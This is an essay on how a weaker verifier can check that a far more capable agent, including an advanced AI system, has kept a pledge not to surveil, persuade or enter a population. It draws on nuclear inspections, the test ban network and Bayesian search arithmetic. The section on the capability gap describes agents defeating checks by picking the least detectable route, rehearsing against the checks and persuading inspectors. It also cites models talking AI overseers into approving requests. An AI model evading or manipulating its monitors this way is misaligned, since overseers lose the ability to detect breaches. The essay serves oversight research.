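# Checking whether a far more capable agent has kept a promise not to influence a population

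## What a pledge to abstain is and what checking one requires

An abstention pledge is a promise not to do something. For example, a state may promise not to test a weapon, a company may promise not to read its customers' messages, and a government may promise to keep its citizens out of a forest where another people lives in isolation. Verification means finding out whether the party that made the promise has kept it, and whoever does this is the verifier. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Caughley's 2016 survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines verification as establishing the truth, accuracy or existence of something, "or the absence thereof". The verifier first monitors the relevant conduct, then analyses evidence that may point to a breach, and then decides whether a breach took place.

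Verification is hardest when the party making the promise has more knowledge, better tools and more resources than the party checking it. This difference, called the capability gap, can exist between a great power and a small state, a technology company and its users, or an advanced AI system and the people who oversee it. If a weaker verifier finds nothing, the promise may have been kept, or a breach may have been too well hidden to detect. How much that result should reassure the verifier depends on what the promise forbids, what trace a breach would leave, and how good the search was.

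### Watching, persuading, entering

There are three main kinds of pledge to leave a population alone. A no-surveillance pledge forbids gathering information about the population. A no-persuasion pledge forbids trying to change what its members believe, want or do. A no-entry pledge forbids crossing into its territory, which may be land or a computer network. Breaches often occur together, because an agent that wants to persuade people well will usually want to watch them first. The three kinds of breach leave quite different traces, meaning physical, digital or social evidence of the forbidden act.

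Entry tends to leave the most evidence. Visitors disturb the ground, drop things, carry germs and meet people who remember them. An intruder in a network leaves login records and altered files, unless it is good at erasing these traces. Much of this evidence is inside the territory, where the population or its allies have some chance of finding it.

Persuasion leaves messages, which may survive in inboxes and archives, and, if it works, changed minds. Changed minds are poor evidence because opinions change for many reasons and a new belief doesn't reveal its source. The people who hold it may not be able to identify the source either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates persuasion, which can work through reasons people consciously weigh, from manipulation, which often works covertly; the most effective manipulation acts on people who do not fully realise how or why their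 judgment is changing. A survey that asks "has anyone been trying to influence you?" will therefore miss many of the cases that matter most.

Watching may leave no trace in the watched population. A satellite camera changes nothing on the ground, and copying a message leaves the original as it was. The watcher holds whatever evidence exists, such as recordings, equipment, payrolls and the software that sorts what it collects. It may also reveal itself by acting on something it could hardly have known otherwise, but a careful watcher will wait or arrange an innocent explanation for how it knew. A verifier with access only to the population can therefore make a fair attempt at checking a no-entry pledge and a partial attempt at checking a no-persuasion pledge, but it has almost no evidence for checking a no-surveillance pledge.

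### Influence and its baseline

To say that an agent influenced a population is to say that people believed or did something they would not have believed or done otherwise. That "otherwise" is the baseline, and influence is a departure from it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form for digital platforms such as video sites. Each person u has a data point z(u), for instance the hours that person spends on a certain kind of video. If the firm takes some action a, such as changing its recommendations, the same person would have the data point z_a(u). Then

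effect of a = the average, over all u, of the expected distance between z(u) and z_a(u)

and the firm's "performative power" is the largest effect that any action open to it could produce.

A pledge concerns the action the firm took, which may be much smaller than the largest one available to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that the measure can assess either what a platform could bring about or the effect of conduct already observed. Verifiers should keep the two apart, since proving that an agent could have swung an election doesn't prove that it did. Hardt and colleagues also point out that measuring one action gives only a lower bound on power. An upper bound would have to cover every action the firm could take, including ones no outsider has thought of. The baseline, z(u), describes people as they are under the platform's present conduct, so if a firm has been steering its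 users for years, it already includes the effects.

Choosing a better baseline is difficult. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several for AI agents meant not to disturb their surroundings. The tests used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. In one gridworld, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that lost reward for irreversible departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been such a departure. If the baseline for a population is "what people believed on the day of the promise", every change of mind counts against the agent, whatever the cause, and the agent has a reason to stop people changing their minds.

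An inaction baseline instead compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent is then not blamed for changes other people caused, but this baseline also led to odd behavior in the experiments. An agent earned a reward by lifting a vase off a belt that was carrying it to destruction, then put the vase back because it would have broken without the agent. Stepwise inaction, which compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, removes that incentive but can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks several steps later, the baseline by then includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by projecting both versions of the world forward and comparing the futures. Slow persuasion also takes effect after a delay, so the natural baseline for a pledge is probably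 the longer one, which is what people would have believed if the agent had done nothing to them since it promised. Nobody can observe that baseline directly, because a country can't be rerun without the agent the way a simulated world can.

On that reading, a system that very many people use cannot have zero influence. OpenAI said in July that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and by November its chatbot ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users a week, according to an OpenAI manager quoted in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Every answer those people read puts some facts first and leaves others out, and without the system they would have read something else. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the general point: "Almost any AI system in contact with humans will influence them".

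ChatGPT's effect on vocabulary is a good illustration, because it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts that after ChatGPT's release, words it overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. To link the rise to ChatGPT, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used a synthetic control, which is a baseline built from other words that had tracked the word in question before the release. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the word and its baseline afterwards. Placebo runs on other words and other dates tested whether the method was finding effects where none should exist.

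Something similar seems to happen with values, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend a decision or advocate any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. On a values questionnaire, those who had chatted moved towards personal interests and away from social ones by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations relative to the readers. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had moved, though words and ideas from the chats stayed in the advice they wrote. Because the readers had also seen AI text, the comparison cannot show how that text affected them. Rahman and colleagues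 also cite some contrary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which short chats with a chatbot told to shift moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. However, those neutral chats were about unrelated matters.

A widely used system could not keep a bare promise of "no influence", and a verifier who took the promise literally would find a breach every day. The pledge has to specify which influence it forbids. It could forbid certain means of influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers arguments or framings, from deception, which plants false beliefs, and coercion, which threatens costs. The pledge could also exempt influence that people ask for, as when someone tells a recommender system to steer them towards more mathematics, an example from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Or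 it could forbid only influence with a certain aim or above a certain size. The verifier will need the messages themselves to check a rule about means, the agent's instructions or motives to check a rule about aims, and a credible baseline to check a rule about size.

For decades, people who certify livestock as free of disease have had to define exactly what that claim means. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) lists four things to settle before the search: what counts as a case, in which population, over what period, and how common the infection would have to be for the claim of freedom to count as false. If a pledge leaves any of these open, the parties may later dispute whether what the verifier found was a violation.

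### True entries and missing ones

Suppose a state agrees to keep no more than a hundred missiles and lists their locations. A verifier can visit those sites and count the missiles, which tests the list's correctness, meaning whether each entry is true. The visits do not test its completeness, meaning whether it leaves anything out, because every entry can be true while the state keeps other missiles elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, treats checking correctness and checking completeness as separate tasks.

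An agent that pledges to abstain declares that it has had no influence, so an inspector has no declared entries to check and must establish that nothing was left out. If the agent keeps a diary with no record of persuasion, every line could be true whether the agent persuaded nobody or omitted the persuasion.

One well-authenticated breach proves that a pledge was broken, but no number of clean inspections can prove that it was kept. Being certain that a herd is free of infection would require testing every animal with a test that never errs. Meletis and colleagues observe that no such test exists and that nobody can test a whole population at once. The IAEA likewise claims to offer only "credible" assurance, not absolute assurance. A verifier can reasonably aim only for a low probability of an undetected breach.

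How much undetected violation to tolerate is partly a political question. Caughley quotes the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who says most people accept that some violations will escape detection and ask only that these be too small to matter, while others find any violation intolerable, whatever its effect. The tolerant view works reasonably well for a promise not to persuade, since some influence is unavoidable, but much less well for a promise not to enter a place, since one visit may do all the harm.

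### What an empty search is worth

If a search finds nothing, the probability that a violation occurred depends on three numbers. The prior, p, is the probability the verifier assigned to a violation before the search. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the search finds a violation if there is one. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that it reports a violation when there is none.

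A search can come up empty because there was a violation and it missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there was none and it raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that a violation took place is the share of missed violations in that total:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Meletis and colleagues set out the same products for disease surveillance, where d goes by the name of sensitivity and 1 − f by that of specificity. Take a verifier who starts with a suspicion of 20% and whose search has a false alarm rate of 5%:

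| Detection probability d | Probability of a violation if the search finds nothing | Probability of a violation if the search reports one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the search is as likely to flag an innocent agent as a guilty one, so its result gives the verifier no reason to become more or less suspicious. If d were lower still, an empty search would be very slight evidence of a violation. "We looked and found nothing" can therefore be anything from strong evidence that the agent kept its promise to no evidence at all, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone.

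The prior is the number people are most likely to dispute, but it matters less when the search is sensitive. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimated the chance that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a tapeworm carried by foxes. Lowering the prior probability of infection to 0.2 raised Sweden's probability of freedom in 2000 from 0.53 to 0.82. By the end of 2009, after years of surveillance, the same change made no difference.

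The 2009 estimates depended on how rare an infection the search was supposed to catch. The main analysis assumed that if the parasite were present, at least 1% of foxes would carry it. When the researchers reduced that figure to 0.05% and kept the same data, the probability of freedom from the parasite fell to 0.54 for Sweden and 0.35 for Norway, while Finland's stayed at 0.98. A claim that an agent has "not influenced the population" can likewise rest on an unstated assumption that any influence would have been widespread.

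Repeating the search helps up to a point. Ten independent searches with d at 0.2 and f at 0.05, all of them empty, would lower the 20% to about 4%. But independence is hard to achieve, and ten searches that miss the same things are worth little more than one. A clean record also doesn't rule out a later violation. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on the search for polio in Australia, describes a limit on how certain we can be that the disease is absent, because it may be reintroduced between periods. In the simplest case, with no false alarms and violations that continue once begun, the probability of a violation just before each check settles at r/d, where r is the chance that one begins in a given period. With r at 2% a year and d at 0.2, the probability settles at 10%, and further clean years don't lower it.

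### How many cases to look at

The evidence is often a large set of separate cases, such as conversations or log entries, and the verifier can read only some of them. If the forbidden act occurs in a share q of cases, the chance that n random cases contain no instance of it is (1 − q) to the power n. For small q, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q, so a verifier needs about that many random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once.

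The same arithmetic also gives the highest rate consistent with having observed no events. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported zero complications that after n operations without one, the complication rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence, provided that n is above 30.

For an act that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the rule requires a sample of 30,000, assuming the verifier recognises every violation in it. If they recognise only a quarter of violations, which is plausible when the persuasion is skilful, the rate they can see falls to one in 40,000 and the required sample rises to 120,000. A sample of 1,000 perfectly understood cases would have just under a 10% chance of revealing a violation, and finding none would lower the 20% suspicion in the earlier example only to 19%. Yet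 if each case is one user, a rate of one in 10,000 would affect 100,000 people among a billion users.

Random sampling also requires a complete set of records. If the agent keeps the records, the verifier cannot sample what it left out. An agent with a purpose will also not spread its violations evenly. Fifty legislators in a population of ten million are one person in 200,000, so the rule would require 600,000 random cases for a good chance of including even one of them. Veterinary inspectors address this problem by testing more heavily where infection is more likely. A verifier can similarly check legislators most closely, but this works only if the agent has not anticipated it and influenced their assistants instead.

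### What the capability gap changes

Unlike a tapeworm, an agent under a pledge may react to the sampling plan. The more capable the agent is relative to the verifier, the less the verifier can treat d as a fixed property of the search.

One reason is that the agent chooses how to break the pledge. Suppose there are ten ways to break it, and the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a violation by nine of them and a 5% chance by the tenth. The average detection probability is 81.5%, and a verifier who put that into the formula would conclude that the risk had fallen from 20% to under 5%. But an agent that knows which way is least likely to be detected would use it, so the right figure for d is 0.05 and the risk is still close to 20%. Nuclear inspectors try to deal with this problem by mapping the plausible paths to bomb material in advance, and the IAEA uses the term "concealment methods"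 for steps a state takes to lower the odds of detection along a path. Mapping works only to the extent that the verifier can think of the paths, and a far more capable agent may have some the verifier has never imagined.

The agent may also know the checks better than the verifier does. It can practise against copies of them and learn where they fail. The verifier has to estimate d from staged violations or from past ones that came to light, which leaves out any that stayed hidden. The verifier is therefore more likely to overestimate d than to underestimate it, and so to be too reassured when a search finds nothing.

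An agent can also influence the inspectors, analysts and officials who pay them, through what they read and whom they talk to. If it persuades them that an odd pattern is innocent, or that their effort belongs elsewhere, it lowers d without hiding anything. Every model that Smith and colleagues tested also managed to shift AI overseers from rejecting a request to approving it. If a no-persuasion pledge covers the verifier, such pressure would itself be a violation, but the person best placed to report it is the one whose judgment it has altered.

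The gap is also a problem for an honest agent. Caughley notes that one use of verification is to let an unjustly accused party show its innocence. A far more capable agent cannot do this just by inviting a weak verifier to look around, because the verifier would expect to find nothing whether the agent was honest or a skilful cheat. The agent has to offer evidence that a cheat could not have produced, or accept limits that close off routes of influence the verifier could never have watched.

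## Nuclear inspectors and the search for undeclared activity

For roughly the first two decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), IAEA inspectors checked whether states' declarations were correct but largely trusted that they were complete. The treaty, in force since 1970, bars states without nuclear weapons from making them. Each such state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement ("safeguards" is the agency's word for its checks), lists its nuclear material and lets inspectors measure it. The inspectors compared their measurements with the state's accounts, sealed containers and left cameras running between visits. If listed material went missing, they had a good chance of noticing.

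Iraq had such an agreement, and its declared material kept passing inspection. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers there, and within months they uncovered a secret programme in which thousands of people were trying to make uranium for a bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher share, so the uranium has to go through an enrichment plant. Iraq was working on several enrichment methods. Some of this work was done at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, in buildings they had no reason to enter. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, but the inspectors went only to declared places, so their chance of finding an undeclared plant was close to zero.

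A year later the agency found that North Korea's declaration was incomplete. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out when a batch was last purified. Samples from the plant pointed to several operations over several years, which contradicted North Korea's account even though nobody had found any hidden plutonium. The agency then asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

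### How the search works

In 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol first requires a much longer declaration, in which the state must list its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, its exports of specialised equipment, every building on its nuclear sites, and any factory that makes parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium gas. The extra entries give inspectors more chances to catch a contradiction. A state with a hidden enrichment plant must leave the plant off one list and also explain why a factory on another list makes more centrifuge parts than the declared plants could use.

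A separate rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally required this no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time a plant could be almost finished.

The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can visit other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state may cover equipment to protect commercial or military secrets. The protocol bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors don't sample a country's buildings at random, and they generally need a specific reason to visit a place outside the declared sites.

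Inspectors wipe cotton cloths over a site's floors, ducts and machinery. Laboratories search the cloths for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure the isotopes in single particles. A particle in which 60% of the uranium is uranium-235 must have come from an enrichment plant, and such particles are very hard to clean away completely. But the measurements can't always show how a particle reached the site. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles at Iranian sites, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Pakistan later gave inspectors parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's account. Treating the particles as proof of secret Iranian enrichment would have raised a false alarm, even though the laboratories had measured them correctly.

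Satellite images help most when analysts already know what a place does. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. But in June 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that North Korea appeared to be extracting plutonium from spent fuel. He based this partly on the almost continuous operation of the steam plant that serves the country's plutonium laboratory. Images are much less informative about a new activity under a roof. In its February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the agency described activity at bombed Iranian enrichment plants but said that without access it could not confirm the activity's nature or purpose.

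Finally, analysts evaluate the state as a whole. They compare its declarations with inspection results, samples, images, trade data, published research and information from other governments, and look for inconsistencies. If the state has both agreements in force, and the analysts find no sign that it diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The agency has to reach this conclusion again every year.

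For declared items, statisticians can design a sample that has a stated chance of revealing a theft of a given size. The agency cannot calculate a similar probability for the broader conclusion, because it would need to know how likely it was to notice a plant it has never seen, in a place it may never have considered. Its analysts can only estimate that likelihood using their judgment.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of the 182 also had Additional Protocols. The agency's conclusions varied a good deal in strength:

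| States in 2024 | Number | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Both agreements, evaluation still open | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
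| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed |

A small quantities protocol simplifies the checks for a state with little or no nuclear material. The original 1974 text restricts the agency so much that the agency no longer draws any conclusion for states that still use it. One of these states apparently also had an Additional Protocol, since 75 and 61 add up to one less than 137.

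The totals for 2025 are almost the same. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. Its evidence that year came from nearly 3,000 checks in the field, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

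The agency can leave an evaluation open without accusing the state of anything. Ukraine again did not get the broader conclusion in 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material, but the agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. For the 31 states with only a comprehensive agreement, a finding of "peaceful" use is weaker than it sounds because it covers only what they declared, and Iraq could have received much the same finding in 1990.

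### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, and a separate UN body looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had not inspected before. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, told the Security Council that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

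The inspectors had also tested the claims that made people suspicious. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the IAEA concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries. Testing such claims is more useful than making the same number of visits to empty buildings, because it removes some of the grounds for suspicion.

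The American government didn't believe the inspectors. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that their return would provide "no assurance whatsoever", and four days before the invasion he said that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong". Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, often said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is true, by the formula in the previous section, only if the search is too weak to tell a guilty state from an innocent one. Enriching uranium takes large buildings, imported parts, a lot of electricity and many specialists. Inspectors who could enter almost any site, take samples and follow up foreign intelligence had a reasonable chance of finding some part of such an effort, so three months of finding nothing should have lowered suspicion considerably.

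Iraq's record did give the doubters a serious argument. Iraq had deceived inspectors in 1991, and it admitted the full scale of its biological weapons programme only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995. But the inspectors who missed the nuclear programme before 1991 had been checking declared material, while those in 2002 were looking for undeclared work, so the earlier failure was poor evidence of how good the later search was. Kamel had also told his questioners that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but this got much less attention than his revelations about what Iraq had hidden.

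After the invasion, the United States controlled Iraq and sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to search again. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and it found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological arsenal in 1991 and kept too few records to prove it. Saddam Hussein also seems to have wanted Iran to remain unsure about what weapons he had. By 2002 his government was telling the truth when it said it had no active nuclear programme, but its conduct over the previous years had destroyed its credibility.

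### Iran's undeclared sites

In Iran, inspectors found signs of undeclared activity, though most of it was old. In 2019 and 2020, they used their wider access to visit three undeclared places, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at each (IAEA, 2025). At a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, extensive "sanitization" had already taken place. Other governments supplied some of the leads. Israel's prime minister, for example, had named Turquzabad in a 2018 speech to the UN.

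The agency spent more than five years asking Iran where the particles came from. In June 2025 Grossi told the Board that Iran had either not answered or given answers that weren't technically credible, and had tried to sanitise the locations. The agency had concluded that the sites were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) lists Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin as sites of the programme. Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad, according to Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*.

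Iran replied that its security services had found signs that sabotage or some other malicious act caused the contamination. Someone could in principle plant uranium particles, but that doesn't explain why Iran cleaned the sites. The evidence still leaves a large gap, because particles can show that uranium was once in a building but not where it went. Grossi said the agency couldn't determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. The discovery also came more than fifteen years after the programme had ended.

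On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared sites. The Board added that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material", which is weaker than saying that Iran had diverted some.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites an interview in which Grossi said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to check material of this kind every month.

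Some inspections resumed. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared facility that had not been attacked, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran did not let them into the bombed sites or report what had happened to the uranium there. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, and the agency asked to inspect it. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards untenable.

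On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, reports a single inspection since then, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran allowed no checks in the field that summer, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. In September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions.

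*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors returned to Bushehr later that month, but by 19 November they had still not entered the bombed sites, and the highly enriched uranium was unaccounted for. They also haven't seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first attacks. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

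### What a refusal of access proves

Refusing access may itself be a breach. Iran's agreement obliges it to report on its material and let inspectors check it, and the agency holds that Iran cannot suspend that duty or make it conditional on an end to threats. The Board could therefore act without proving that Iran had hidden any material. A pledge to abstain has the same advantage if it includes a duty to give access, because the verifier can show that access was refused even when it can't tell what, if anything, is being hidden.

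A refusal is evidence of a hidden violation only to the extent that violators refuse more often than innocent states do. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier puts the chance of a violation at 20% and expects 90% of violators to refuse. If 30% of innocent states would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to about 43%. If 80% of them would, it rises only to about 22%. The reason for refusing therefore matters. North Korea turned inspectors away from its waste sites in 1993 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, when it had no active nuclear programme.

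Iran has an obvious innocent reason to refuse, because a list of where its uranium is now could help someone bomb it. The Associated Press reports that Iran has complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed the need to keep inspectors' information confidential. Iran would have this reason whether or not it was moving uranium to a secret plant, so its refusal since the attacks is weaker evidence of cheating than a similar refusal in peacetime would be. Its failure to explain the older sites is probably stronger evidence, because that failure began years before the attacks.

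Refusing inspectors access destroys assurance, whatever the motive. Inspectors depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that lets them rely on earlier measurements. Once that record breaks, they have to measure everything again, and a later inspection can't fully make up for the missing months. If inspectors reach the Isfahan tunnels and find 300 kg of the 440.9 kg, the rest could be under rubble elsewhere or in a building they don't know about.

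### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons programme, breaking the treaty on an enormous scale. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the story plausible for years. The fullest evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Insiders can explain what a building is for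 even when it looks like a vaccine factory from above and perhaps from inside. But a verifier can't decide when one will come forward, and Pasechnik did so fourteen years after the treaty took effect. An agent that needs few human helpers also leaves few people who could defect. Defectors can also lie. An Iraqi with the code name Curveball invented mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the American government presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003, when inspectors in Iraq were finding nothing.

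## The nuclear test ban and the disputed event of June 2020

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no working inspectorate either, but it has a worldwide network of sensors. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but it has not yet entered into force. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has been building the network in the meantime. As of February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026).

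The network uses four technologies. Seismic stations record waves that travel through rock, and are the main means of detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations pick up explosions in the sea. Infrasound stations record sound too low for people to hear, which can travel across continents from a blast in the air. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and some also collect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground after a buried explosion. Data from the first three can be used to work out the time, place and rough size of an explosion, but proving that it was nuclear usually requires radioactive debris.

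Much of this evidence crosses borders by itself, unlike the evidence IAEA inspectors look for. North Korea can keep inspectors out, but the network still detected seismic waves from all six of its declared tests.

### A published limit

The network can identify a test with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The stations also record much weaker tremors, but Floyd told diplomats in Geneva that the CTBTO cannot confidently determine the origin of everything the stations record (Floyd, 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*).

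The network's actual detection limit varies by location. Near a known test site, analysts know from recordings of past tests what to look for, and the network may be able to detect explosions of a few tonnes or less. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, takes this estimate from a 2020 report by two experts at an American weapons laboratory.

Publishing the 500-tonne limit helps people see that a lack of detections is good evidence against a large test but weak evidence against a small one. In October 2025, Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, had said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Taken literally, that would make a lack of detections proof that nobody had tested. A state planning to cheat could also use the published limit to decide how small to keep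 its test, though one with its own seismologists could probably work out the limit anyway.

The pledge has no such threshold. The United States and others read it as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, though Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, point out that the treaty never defines a nuclear test. On the American reading, a state can break its promise with an explosion far too small for the network to identify. Whether such a test matters depends on what the state could learn from it. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield devices, and that tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton (1,000 tonnes) could help improve designs. China has conducted 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China probably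 has more to learn from a small test than the United States does.

### The accusation and the two statements

On 6 February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. DiNanno (2026) said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China had hidden the tests by decoupling, or exploding a device inside a large underground cavity so that the surrounding rock shakes less. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

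Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February in a talk transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026). At 09:18 UTC, a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, because it resembled neither an earthquake nor the string of small blasts that miners use. He also called it a "probable explosion". Newsday reported that six days later he told diplomats in Geneva that this judgment came from comparing the signal with past explosions and earthquakes.

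The CTBTO's public account changed over the same period. On 6 February, Floyd said that the network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not altered this finding. On 17 February, the day Yeaw gave the event's time to the minute, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

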